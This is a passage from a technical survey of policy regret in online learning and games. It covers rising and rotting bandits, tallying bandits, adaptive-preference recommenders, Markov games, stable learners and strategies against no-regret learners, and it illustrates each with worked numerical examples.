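An agency that always uses the experienced worker has zero external regret, because the untrained trainee would have scored 0.002 on any task. Hedge, with its usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, stops using the trainee when the trainee's score is about 0.25. It keeps its external regret to about 59 but loses almost a third of the achievable reward.

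The algorithm of Heidari and colleagues works in phases:

1. Use each remaining action once.
2. Calculate a low estimate of each action's total reward over all T rounds, assuming that its reward stays at the latest value.
3. Calculate a high estimate, assuming that every further use adds as much as the latest one did, until the reward reaches 1.
4. Discard any action whose high estimate is below another action's low estimate.

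The experienced worker's estimates are both 6,000. The trainee's low estimate passes 6,000 in phase 305, when the latest score is 0.61, and the algorithm then gives the trainee all the remaining tasks. By then it has used the experienced worker 305 times, each time scoring 0.3 less than the trainee's final score, which explains the regret of 92.

In general, the policy regret is at most kτ, where τ is the number of phases the algorithm needs to separate the best action from the rest. Heidari and colleagues prove that this algorithm's regret is sublinear for any fixed set of reward curves, but they give no rate. τ can be large. Suppose several trainees improve identically for 1,000 tasks, after which all but one stop improving. No learner can identify the exception without giving someone 1,000 tasks. If that number grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

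*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) reports that linear regret is unavoidable in the worst case. Recent work therefore guarantees a fraction of the best total reward instead. With k actions, the best guaranteed fraction is of order 1/k for deterministic algorithms and, up to a logarithmic factor, 1/√k for randomized ones.

The high estimate requires the assumption that gains shrink. The habit-forming item gives a reward of 0.3 on each of its first three showings, then jumps to 0.9. After two showings its reward looks flat, so the algorithm would discard it. Heidari and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can handle rising rewards without this assumption.

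Low policy regret is much easier to achieve if rewards can only fall with use. The learner tries each action once and then always chooses the one that gave the highest reward when last used. Heidari and colleagues prove that its policy regret is at most k, the number of actions, however long the game lasts, even compared with the best sequence of actions. The learner discovers that an action has decayed by using it once too often, which loses at most 1 per action.

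These results assume that the learner sees exact rewards. For decaying rewards observed with random noise, *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* gives an algorithm that averages each action's recent rewards over windows of increasing length. Its regret is of order √(kT) up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as when rewards never change.

A learner can no longer guarantee low policy regret under decay if one action's reward declines with use and another's declines with time. Suppose that on each of 1,000 nights a streaming service offers either a series worth 1 or a live tournament worth 0.5. In one case, the series stays at 1 forever. In the other, the series has only 500 good episodes, and the tournament ends after night 500. The service can't tell the cases apart during the first 500 nights. In the first case, each of those nights spent on the tournament loses 0.5. In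 the second, each one spent on the series loses 0.5, because it uses up an episode that the service will need later. These losses add up to 250 across the two cases, so the regret is at least 125 in one of them. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that every learner has linear regret in the worst case for such combinations.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

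Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, assume that each action's reward rises by shrinking amounts up to an unknown tipping point and only falls after it. Their algorithm, Single-Peaked Optimism, first uses each action about ln T times and then always chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. While an action's reward is rising, the estimate adds the latest gain for each future use until the reward reaches 1. Once the reward has fallen, the estimate holds it at its latest value.

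In the trainee example, this algorithm gives the experienced worker only about ten tasks, so its policy regret is about 3. If the trainee had stopped improving at 0.3, the algorithm would have detected this on the 151st task and switched back, having lost about 68. Lindner and colleagues prove sublinear policy regret for exact rewards, again without a rate. For noisy rewards, they offer a heuristic with no regret guarantee. It searches for the most favourable rising curve that fits the observations within their margins of error, and treats the action as falling if there is none.

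One experiment simulates a bank using American credit scores from 2003. In each round, the bank chooses one of four ethnic groups and lends to the group's highest-scoring remaining applicant. The reward is the change in the group's average score, where a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. Single-Peaked Optimism outperforms EXP3 and five other algorithms over long horizons, but simpler algorithms can do better over short ones. A simulated recommender whose items lose their novelty gives a similar result.

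Lindner and colleagues use policy regret to measure long-term disparity, because a bank that looks only at immediate returns may neglect a group with more potential. They accept that need and rights should often take precedence over this criterion. Their simulation also provides only limited evidence about lasting effects. A group's reward eventually falls because the bank has already lent to its strongest applicants, so the curves reflect a shrinking pool of applicants more than any change in the people.

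A user who tires of a song but enjoys it again after a break doesn't fit the model, because the reward rises after falling.

### Competing with every sequence

Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, call policy regret *complete* if the comparator class contains every sequence of T actions. The diner who always eats rice has no policy regret compared with the best single dish, but his complete policy regret is 200.

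Low complete policy regret is impossible even in some oblivious environments. If a coin toss decides in each round which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, the best sequence of actions earns T over T rounds, while every learner earns T/2 on average. Malik and colleagues therefore require a fixed reaction rule, meaning that the same recent actions lead to the same average reward in every round.

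Even if the environment follows a fixed rule with limited memory, low policy regret may not be achievable. For example, one action might give a reward only after a particular sequence of 20 actions, like a combination lock. With two actions, there are about a million possible sequences, and the learner gets no hint that it is close to the right one.

A *tallying bandit* excludes such locks. The average reward depends only on the current action and how many of the last w rounds, including the current one, the learner spent on it, so the order of the actions doesn't matter. With ten actions and a window of ten rounds, the learner has to estimate 100 averages, although there are ten billion possible recent histories. The diner fits this model with w = 2, since curry is worth 0.9 if he has eaten it once in the last two days, including today, and 0.3 if he has eaten it twice.

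If rewards have no noise, the learner can repeat each action w times, observe all the values and calculate the best sequence. Its complete policy regret is then at most (w + 1)k. With noise, Malik and colleagues use an algorithm that considers only sequences that repeat every √T rounds. This restriction reduces the total reward by at most order w√T. If we divide the best sequence into √T blocks of √T rounds, at least one block does as well as the average. Repeating that block loses at most w rounds of reward at the start of each repetition, while the window still contains the end of the previous repetition.

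The algorithm estimates the average rewards in stages and discards sequences that are clearly worse than the best remaining one. To estimate the average reward for a combination of action and tally, it plays the surviving sequence in which that combination occurs most often. It ignores the first half of each run, so that earlier actions don't distort the estimate.

With k actions and a window of length w, the algorithm's complete policy regret over T rounds is of order wk√T, up to logarithmic factors. Malik and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than order √(wkT), so linear regret is unavoidable in the worst case if the window grows in proportion to T. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because it must compare k^√T sequences, or 2¹⁰⁰ for two actions and 10,000 rounds. With two actions, a window of two and 95% confidence, the stated upper bound on its regret is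 also larger than T until about six billion rounds.

The model fits a viewer whose interest in a genre depends on how much of it they have watched this month, but not a viewer following a story, who enjoys the second episode only after the first.

### Small and smooth reactions

Some learners choose a quantity, such as a price or a dose, and can change it gradually. Anava, Hazan and Mannor study this case in *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013). Suppose a seller's loss in round t is fₜ(xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ), where xₜ is today's price and customers remember the last m prices. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) sets out the assumptions in this form:

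- Changing any one of the prices by a small amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount.
- The loss from keeping one price x throughout, fₜ(x, …, x), is a convex function of x. In terms of rewards, the curve has no separate peaks.
- After each round, the learner sees the whole function fₜ, including what the loss would have been after different recent prices.

Under the last assumption, the learner can calculate the comparator's loss, which full-information feedback alone doesn't allow. The T^(2/3) lower bound for full information therefore doesn't apply.

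The algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round, the seller moves the price a small step in the direction that would have reduced fₜ(x, …, x). *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) explains that this works because the price moves slowly. If each step is at most 0.001, the last ten prices are within 0.01 of today's. With L = 0.1, the loss is then within 0.0055 of what it would have been if the seller had charged today's price all along. Memory therefore adds little to the regret, and the seller doesn't need to hold prices fixed in blocks.

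With steps proportional to 1/√T, policy regret is of order √T for a fixed memory, compared with the previous bound of order T^(2/3). For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the new bound is of order log T. Anava and colleagues also give a randomized algorithm with policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for convex losses that can change abruptly.

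Without convexity, a learner that improves its reward in small steps can settle on the worse option, as the habit-forming item shows. Suppose a service shows this item at random in a share x of rounds and the plain item in the rest. The probability that the user saw the habit-forming item in each of the last three rounds is x³, so the average reward is 0.6 − 0.3x + 0.6x⁴. This falls from 0.6 at x = 0 to about 0.49 at x = 0.5, then rises to 0.9 at x = 1. A service that starts below x = 0.5 and changes x in small steps towards higher reward ends up showing only the plain item.

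Hu and colleagues cap the total size of the environment's reactions instead of its memory. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, receives full-information feedback and is given a trusted baseline, such as a standard medical treatment. At first it follows the baseline almost entirely, and it increases Hedge's share only after the baseline has performed clearly worse than another action.

Their theorem bounds external regret. Under the cap on reactions, external regret against the best action is of order √(T log k) log² T. External regret against the baseline is of order log² T in every environment. The cap also keeps the gap between external and policy regret to order √T, which gives a policy regret bound against the best action.

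This matters most for the safety guarantee, which needs no cap. Suppose the bait service uses the plain item as its baseline and then shows bait in all 1,000 rounds. It earns 100 more than the plain item would have earned on the same history, so its regret relative to the baseline is −100, even though following the baseline from the start would have earned about twice as much. Reactions in this environment can reach 0.4 in every round, far above the cap, so the service can meet the guarantee and still earn much less than its safe option would have.

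The cap fits an investor whose trades barely move prices, but it doesn't fit every environment with a short memory. Hu and colleagues note that switching costs depend on only one past round but can change rewards by more than the cap allows.

### Users whose tastes follow what they choose

A recommender usually offers several items and lets the user choose among them. Agarwal and Brown model this in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022). The service selects a menu, and the user picks one item from it at random, with probability proportional to the item's current score. The scores depend on a memory vector, which records each item's share of the user's past choices. Each item also has a reward for the service, which can change over time in any way.

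The learner chooses the menu, but the user chooses from it, so the learner may be unable to make the user take the same item every day. Suppose there are three items, menus contain two, and every score lies between 0.5 and 1. If every menu includes news, the user picks it between one third and two thirds of the time, depending on the scores, so the learner can't raise the share of news to 90%. A 60% share is possible if the user likes news but not otherwise. An equal split among the three items is possible whatever the user has chosen before.

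The comparator set contains the mixes of items that the service can produce immediately after every possible history by drawing menus at random with suitable probabilities. Agarwal and Brown call these mixes everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions, or EIRD. A comparator from this set earns the same total reward on the learner's history as on its own, because both histories permit the same mix and an item's reward doesn't depend on past choices. External and policy regret are therefore equal for this set.

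Agarwal and Brown prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against the larger set of all fixed distributions over menus, when each distribution is evaluated under the tastes it would have created. A menu may lead to valuable tastes only if the service shows it in nearly every round, and a service that commits to one menu may turn out to have chosen wrongly. They prove the same for the set of mixes that are possible at one particular memory vector, such as the one in which every item has an equal share. The user's memory may have moved away from that vector by the time the service learns which mix is best.

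In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), Brown and Agarwal study users whose memory gives less weight to older choices. They obtain sublinear regret against the EIRD set if the memory's effective length grows as a power of T. If preferences are *scale-bounded*, which roughly means that an item's score grows in proportion to its share of the user's memory, they can compete with almost every mix of items. The user then comes to like whatever they have chosen often, so the service can reach a distant mix by gradually changing their tastes.

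A short memory makes this problem harder. With a memory of fixed length, regret against the EIRD set can grow faster than any power of the number of items, even if the items' rewards never change. A user with a long memory changes slowly, so the service has time to learn the preferences near the current memory vector before those preferences shift. The scale-bounded model fits a listener who grows fonder of familiar music, but not one who gets bored by repetition, because that listener's interest in an item falls as its share of the memory rises.

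### Environments with a state

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model an environment as a *Markov decision process*. In each round, the environment is in one of several states. The state and the learner's action determine the average reward and the probability of each possible next state, and these numbers don't change over time. The comparator is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

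Regret in a Markov decision process compares the learner with the best such rule, followed from the start. That rule is evaluated in the states that its own actions produce, so this regret already accounts for the learner's influence and is a form of policy regret. Any environment with memory m and a fixed reaction rule is a Markov decision process whose state is the last m actions. Malik and colleagues note that complete policy regret is then the standard measure of performance in reinforcement learning. In the bait example, the state is whether the previous item was bait, and the best rule is to show the plain item in both states.

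Limited memory ensures that the learner can recover from any mistake within m rounds. In a general Markov decision process, the *diameter* D limits the average recovery time instead. D is the largest average number of rounds that the fastest strategy needs to get from any one state to any other. It is 1 in the bait example and 3 for the habit-forming item, because the service needs three showings to form the habit. D is at least 100 if a user who has muted an app's reminders takes 100 days on average to turn them back on, and it is infinite if there is a trap.

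*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order DS√(kT), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, and follows the rule that would earn the most if the most favourable of these values were true. The diameter D limits the harm from a wrong estimate of where an action leads, because the learner can get from the worse of two states to the better one in at most D rounds on average, and it loses at most 1 in each. The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(DSkT), so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

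This bound can be useless when there are many states. For example, treating a tallying bandit as an ordinary Markov decision process gives about k^w states, even though the learner can move between any two of them in w rounds.

### Why a fixed reaction rule allows √T

A Markov game adds an opponent whose actions also affect the state. The learner follows one strategy throughout each episode of several rounds, and the opponent chooses its own strategy in response. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends the theorem about the ruinous first action to this setting, with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's strategy in the first episode. External regret is again zero, and policy regret is again linear.

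This opponent follows the same reaction rule throughout, so a fixed rule isn't enough to make low policy regret possible if memory is unlimited. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order √T by assuming that the opponent has a fixed rule and limited memory, and that it responds similarly to similar strategies.

Limiting the environment's memory is by itself enough only for policy regret of order T^(2/3) under bandit feedback, because rewards may also change over time for reasons unrelated to the learner. When rewards drift unpredictably, the learner has to keep switching between two actions to compare them, on the order of 10,000 times if their rewards differ by 0.01.

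Under a fixed reaction rule, the average reward for a given action and recent history is the same in every round. The learner can therefore compare two actions by using each for 40,000 consecutive rounds, switching only once. If the noise is independent across rounds with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, each average has a standard error of at most 0.0025, which is usually small enough to reveal a gap of 0.01. The learner loses 400 in reward while using the worse action, plus the penalty for one switch.

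The learner can play each remaining action in one long run, discard the actions that are clearly worse, and repeat with runs twice as long. This requires only about k log T switches. Each switch affects at most m rounds, so the reactions add a term of order mk log T to the usual regret of order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, by Raman Arora, applies this idea when the learner sees only part of the state. Examples include a self-driving car among human drivers and a security system facing attackers who probe it. Besides limited memory and a fixed reaction rule, the paper makes two main assumptions:

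- A small change in the learner's strategy, as it appears from the opponent's observations, causes only a small change in the opponent's response.
- If two theories of how the world works differ, the difference shows up within a fixed number of consecutive observations.

The algorithm divides the game into epochs and uses one strategy throughout each. At the start of an epoch, it finds all the models of the world and the opponent that are consistent with its data, and chooses the strategy with the highest reward under the most favourable model. The maximum epoch length doubles each time. If no epoch ends early, a million episodes need only about 20 epochs, so an opponent who remembers ten episodes is still responding to an earlier strategy in at most about 200 episodes. Mini-batched EXP3, with the best block length for a memory of 10, can have up to 29,000 such rounds out of a million.

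An epoch also ends as soon as the observations contradict the model the strategy relies on. Arora proves that the algorithm needs this test. Without it, the learner could continue a bad strategy for half the game.

For episodes of H rounds, policy regret is of order √T plus a term of order mH log T due to the opponent's memory. The factor in front of √T depends on H and on the *Eluder dimension*, which measures how many strategies the learner may have to try before it can predict the response to the others. If the Eluder dimension is d, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT), even if the learner sees the whole state and the opponent never reacts. Arora extends the upper bound to opponents whose memory never ends but fades at a geometric rate.

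Drivers who brake a little earlier when a self-driving car approaches a little faster fit these assumptions. A driver who gives way to the car only below a certain speed can break the smoothness assumption, because a tiny change in the car's strategy may produce a completely different response. Drivers who are still learning how these cars behave don't have a fixed reaction rule, since the same manoeuvre may make them stop this year and overtake next year.

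## Environments that are themselves learners

An environment that contains another learning algorithm has no fixed reaction rule, but most learning algorithms change their behaviour slowly. In 2018, Arora and colleagues used this to prove that two slowly changing algorithms playing against each other both have low policy regret, if the comparison covers only reactions to recent actions.

### Stable learners

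When two learners play a repeated game, each is the other's environment. Player 1's reward depends on player 2's action, which depends on what player 1 did earlier. If player 2 uses Hedge, its weights depend on every past round, so player 1 faces an environment with unlimited memory, and mini-batching offers no guarantee.

Arora and colleagues therefore change the definition of policy regret. For a comparator that repeats action a, the m-action version is

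Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋ₘ, **a, …, a**) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

with m copies of a, including the one in the current round. Everything before those m rounds remains the learner's own history. With m = 1 this is external regret, and with m = T it is ordinary policy regret. It also equals ordinary policy regret if the environment's memory is shorter than m.

An algorithm is *stable* if the opponent's last few actions have little effect on what it does next. To measure this, at each round we replace the opponent's last m actions with any others and calculate how far the algorithm's probabilities move. The algorithm is (m, S(T)) stable if the expected sum of these distances over T rounds is at most S(T).

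Hedge is stable because its learning rate is of order 1/√T, so each round changes its probabilities only slightly. Its S(T) is of order m√T. EXP3 has the same order of stability. Its weights can jump after it draws an unlikely action, but such draws are rare enough to keep the average change small. Tit-for-tat is unstable because changing the opponent's last move reverses tit-for-tat's next move.

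Theorem 3.4 of the 2018 paper considers two players whose algorithms have external regret R₁(T) and R₂(T) and are both (m, S(T)) stable. It states that player 1's expected m-action policy regret is at most

R₁(T) + ‖P₁‖ S(T),

where ‖P₁‖ is a constant that depends only on player 1's payoffs. The same bound holds for player 2, with R₂ and P₂. The proof for player 1 has two steps:

1. Compare action a with player 1's own actions, given what player 2 actually did. The difference is external regret, so it is at most R₁(T).
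2. Now let player 2 react to a in the rounds just before the current one. Player 2's algorithm is stable, so its probabilities move by at most S(T) in total. This changes the comparator's reward by at most ‖P₁‖ S(T).

Suppose both players have two actions and use Hedge for 10,000 rounds, and m is 10. Replacing player 1's previous nine actions changes player 2's probabilities by at most 0.053 in any round, which adds at most 530 to the comparator's total. Hedge's external regret is at most 118, so the 10-action policy regret is at most 648, or 0.065 a round. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.0065 a round.

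Player 1 doesn't need blocks or a model of its opponent. Its guarantee comes from its own low external regret and player 2's stability. The theorem doesn't apply to the bait example because the user reacts fully to a single item.

### Policy equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out gains from switching to one fixed action only if the other players don't react. In a *policy equilibrium*, no player would gain by switching to one fixed action once the other player has reacted to the switch.

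This definition requires a description of how each player would react, so Arora and colleagues use probabilities over reaction rules instead of actions. If players remember one round, a reaction rule assigns a response to each action the other player may have just taken. The rules generate a sequence of action pairs, whose long-run frequencies determine each player's average reward. If player 1 switches to always playing a, player 2 responds to a according to its rules, which changes the frequencies and player 1's average. The rules form a policy equilibrium if neither player can raise their own average with such a switch. When both players have sublinear policy regret, their average play approaches the set of these equilibria.

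Every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium. To prove this, Arora and colleagues construct stable algorithms with low external regret that converge to any given coarse correlated equilibrium. Both players follow the equilibrium's pattern in blocks of √T rounds and check after each block whether the actual frequencies match it. A player who finds a mismatch completes one more block and then switches permanently to EXP3. This delay keeps a few recent actions from affecting what a player does now, which makes the algorithms stable. By Theorem 3.4 they also have low policy regret, so the equilibrium they converge to is a policy equilibrium.

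Some policy equilibria are not coarse correlated equilibria. In this game from the paper's appendix, the column player always gets 1, and the table shows the row player's reward:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 0.75 | 0 |
| Row plays b | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the column player plays c in the round after the row player plays a, and d in the round after the row player plays b. The row player then earns 0.75 a round by always playing a. If it switched to b, it would earn 1 once and nothing afterwards, so always playing a is part of a policy equilibrium. It is not part of a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the row player would earn 1 a round from b if the column player kept playing c.

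The column player in this example is unstable, because one action by the row player completely changes its next move. Two learners with low external regret always approach the smaller set, even if both are stable. Theorem 3.4 therefore doesn't help them reach the additional equilibria, some of which have higher rewards.

With three or more players, reactions are harder to define. Player 1's action may change what player 2 does, which may later change what player 3 does, so a reaction can outlast every player's memory. Arora and colleagues leave open what low policy regret should mean in that case.

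### When the opponent learns slowly

The m-action version of policy regret misses an influence that builds up over many rounds. In this game, the first number in each cell is the row player's reward and the second is the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

(Dividing the row player's rewards by 4 would put them in the usual range without changing the argument.) Up always earns the row player 1 more than Down. But the column player prefers Left against Up and Right against Down, and the row player gains 2 when the column player chooses Right. If the column player uses Hedge for 10,000 rounds, the approximate results are:

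| | Always Up | Always Down |
|---|---|---|
| Row player's reward | 20,120 | 29,880 |
| External regret | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10-action policy regret | 0 | 9,980 |
| Policy regret over the whole game | 9,760 | 0 |

If the row player always plays Down, the column player learns to choose Right within a few hundred rounds. In the 10-action version, the comparator plays Down for only ten rounds after a long history of Up. Those ten rounds reduce the probability of Left by at most 0.053, which is worth about 0.11 to the row player, while choosing Down loses 1. For the column player to favour Right, Down would have to replace more than half of the history. The number of replaced actions must therefore grow in proportion to T, and the theorem's bound, of order m√T, then exceeds T.

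If the row player also uses Hedge, it plays Down only about 240 times in 10,000 rounds. Both players then have low external regret and low 10-action policy regret, as the theorem guarantees, but the row player earns little more than 2 a round when it could have earned nearly 3. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that in games, every sequence of play with no external regret also has no policy regret. This game is a counterexample when the comparison covers the whole game.

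Always playing Down raises the row player's payoff without lowering that of the column player, which earns about 9,940 in both cases. Other strategies do exploit the column player.

### Exploiting a learner with low external regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn against an opponent with low external regret. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by committing to a fixed mix of actions to which the opponent best responds. In the game above, a row player that commits to Down slightly more than half the time makes Right the best response and earns almost 3.5 a round, from a near-even mix of 3 and 4.

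Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the player can always earn roughly the Stackelberg value or more. According to *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), one of these assumptions is that the learner has no weakly dominated action, which is an action that some other action never does worse than and sometimes does better than.

The row player can reach this value by playing Down for 5,000 rounds and then Up for 5,000. By the halfway point, Right has such a large lead that Hedge keeps choosing it almost until the end. The row player earns about 34,760, while the column player's reward falls to about 5,000. The column player still has almost no external regret, because always Left and always Right would each have earned exactly 5,000.

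Deng and colleagues show that if the learner has only two actions, nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg value against it. Low external regret then implies low swap regret, because replacing every Right with Left is the same as always playing Left. In the rounds where the learner chooses Right, Right must therefore be close to a best response to the row player's average mix over those rounds. The row player could have committed to that mix, so its average reward in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to Left.

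With three actions, low external regret no longer implies low swap regret, and the player may be able to earn more. Consider this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5, 0.55 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Down | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 |

The row player's Stackelberg value is 0.5. The row player can earn more only if the column player chooses Right, but Right is a best response only if the row player chooses Up at least half the time.

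Suppose the column player always takes the action with the highest total reward so far, as Hedge approximately does in a long game. The row player plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000:

1. During the first half, the column player chooses Left and the row player earns 2,500. At halfway, the column player's totals are 2,750 for Left, 2,500 for Right and 0 for Middle.
2. Once the row player switches to Down, Right overtakes Left after 500 rounds, in which the row player earns another 250.
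3. Middle gains 1 a round and Right gains 0.5, so Middle catches up with Right only at the end of the game. Until then the column player chooses Right, and the row player earns 4,500.

The row player earns 7,250 in total, or 0.725 per round. The column player earns 5,000, the same as it would have earned by always playing Right or always playing Middle, so its external regret is zero. But playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 2,250 more, so its swap regret is large.

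Deng and colleagues prove that in some games a player can earn more than the Stackelberg value against *mean-based* learners. These learners, which include Hedge, rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. If the learner also has low swap regret, the player can earn at most the Stackelberg value, however many actions there are.

Finding the best strategy against a mean-based learner is hard because the player must plan how the learner's totals will change over the whole game. Deng and colleagues express this as a control problem, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines its computational difficulty. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli study what two players can earn when their regret requirements differ, for example when one has low swap regret and the other's regret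 is unrestricted.

In both games, the best strategy changes from one action to another during play, so no single repeated action earns as much.

### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues object that the 2018 theorem compares the learner only with constant actions and requires opponents that hardly respond to recent events. They propose *repeated policy regret*, in which both sides use strategies that assign action probabilities to each history of play:

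repeated policy regret = max_π̂ J(π̂, σ) − J(π, σ).

Here π is the learner's sequence of strategies, π̂ is the comparator's and σ is the opponents'. J is the learner's expected total reward when everyone follows these strategies from the first round. The opponents' strategies are the same in both terms, but they produce different actions because the comparator creates a different history. The comparator can react to that history and change its strategy over time.

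Without further limits, the learner can't keep this regret sublinear. Liu and colleagues prove that three restrictions are necessary.

*The comparator must not change its strategy too much.* Suppose the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess. A comparator that can change freely guesses correctly in every round, so the regret over T rounds is at least T/2.

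*The comparator must not have perfect memory.* If it did, a single fixed strategy could count the rounds played so far and guess correctly in each, and the regret would again be at least T/2.

*The opponents must not have perfect memory, even of just one round.* To prove this, Liu and colleagues add two moves, M₁ and M₂, to the opponent's options in a prisoner's dilemma. The opponent plays as follows:

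1. In round 1 it plays M₁ or M₂.
2. In round 2 it copies the learner's first move if it played M₁, and does the opposite if it played M₂.
3. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move.

The opponent needs to remember only the previous round, but because it repeats its own move, the learner's first action determines what the opponent plays for the rest of the game. An opponent with a memory of one round can thus create an environment with unlimited memory. The opponent picks M₁ or M₂ according to the learner's probabilities, so that it ends up defecting with a probability of at least one half. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner earns at most 0.625 a round from round 2, while the best constant action earns at least 0.75. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least about 125.

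A fixed limit on the opponents' memory is therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues instead require that the influence of old events fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one of them must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. This rules out the opponent above, because events before those L rounds can barely change the probabilities of its next move, so it can't pass on a message with certainty. The condition also rules out Hedge, which gives the first round as much weight as the latest. Some regularized learning algorithms satisfy the condition.

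### Three algorithms

Even under these restrictions, repeated policy regret is hard to minimize, because a change in strategy affects the probabilities of all later histories. Total reward is therefore not a concave function of the strategy, so improving the strategy in small steps may lead to a poor result. Liu and colleagues offer three approaches.

The learner can use an optimization oracle, a procedure assumed to find the best strategy even when the problem isn't concave. The learner divides the game into blocks and starts afresh in each. Within a block, it repeatedly chooses the strategy that would have done best so far, after adding some random noise. If the comparator's strategy can change by at most P in total, regret is of order T^0.8 P^0.2, plus errors from an inexact oracle and from ignoring distant history. Such an oracle may be computationally intractable.

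*Local* repeated policy regret considers changing the strategy in one round at a time and adds up the gains from these changes, including the effects of any later reactions. This makes the problem linear, and the learner can improve its strategy by small gradient steps. The average local regret is at most of order √(P/T), plus an error that shrinks exponentially with the number m of past rounds considered. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with m.

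Local regret can detect immediate harm but may miss slow benefits. In the bait example, a service that always shows bait has high local regret, because showing one plain item would lose 0.1 at once and gain 0.4 in the next round. But a service that never shows the habit-forming item has no local regret, because showing it once would lose 0.3 without forming the habit.

Liu and colleagues treat the game as a Markov game. If players remember at most M rounds, the last M rounds can serve as the state. The method optimizes how often each combination of state and action occurs, because average reward is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies must match the opponents' strategies, which the learner discovers only after choosing its own, so the method requires opponents whose strategies change slowly. It needs on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds to reach an average regret of ε, where Δ is the total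 change in the opponents' and comparator's strategies. For a fixed Δ, halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds.

The guarantees for the first two approaches cover only opponents that react very weakly. With two players, they require γ to be at most 1/8, so the history of play can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most 8/7. The closest permitted strategy to tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.53 after the learner cooperates and 0.47 after it defects. With Liu and colleagues' payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses at least 0.2 immediately and gains at most about 0.05 in the next round. Always defecting is therefore best, so a learner with these guarantees has no reason to cooperate.

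The Markov game approach uses a weaker condition, requiring players to have limited memory and to play every action with at least some minimum probability after every history. This allows a version of tit-for-tat that copies the learner's last move 95% of the time. Against this opponent, the learner earns 0.57 a round by always cooperating and 0.24 by always defecting. The randomness also means that earlier moves carry less information about later ones as the game goes on. If an opponent repeats its own previous move 95% of the time and otherwise switches, its first move is almost useless for predicting its behaviour 50 rounds later.

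### The Stag Hunt experiment

Liu and colleagues test the local method in Stag Hunt, a game in which each player hunts either a stag or a hare. Each player gets 1 if both hunt the stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares, but hunting hares is safer.

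Liu and colleagues have both players minimize local repeated policy regret for 100,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.01. They repeat this 10,000 times from random starting strategies, for memories of one, two and three rounds. They report that the method leads players to the better equilibrium more often, and attribute this to the larger set of equilibria in the repeated game.

In the baseline case, the two players have no memory, and hunting the stag is better for a player only if the other does so with a probability above 2/3. If both adjust their probabilities by small gradient steps from uniformly random starting points, we calculate that they end up hunting the stag in about 22% of cases, and their average reward is about 0.61. With memory, one player's choice of the stag can make the other more likely to choose it in the next round, which gives both a further reason to try it.

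The experiment concerns which of two equilibria the players reach. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even in a single round, unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players use the same algorithm, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a different kind of opponent.

All three methods also rely on more information than players usually have. After each round, the learner needs to know the opponents' action probabilities for every possible recent history, including histories that never occurred. Even full-information feedback doesn't reveal these. If the learner could see the opponent's whole strategy in the Up/Down game, it could calculate how the column player would respond to a long run of Down without playing one.

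Liu and colleagues cite two impossibility results, by Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012) and by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), for learners that can't observe the opponent's full strategy. These results must concern regret that includes the opponent's responses, since EXP3 guarantees low external regret against any opponent. Loftin and Oliehoek's measure, *adaptive regret*, equals repeated policy regret when strategies are fixed over time and memory is unrestricted. Liu and colleagues' own examples show that this regret is linear in the worst case even if the learner sees the opponent's strategy after each round. Their positive results therefore depend both on limiting the opponent's memory and on letting the learner observe how the opponent would have reacted.

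## What each definition implies for learners that change the people who reward them

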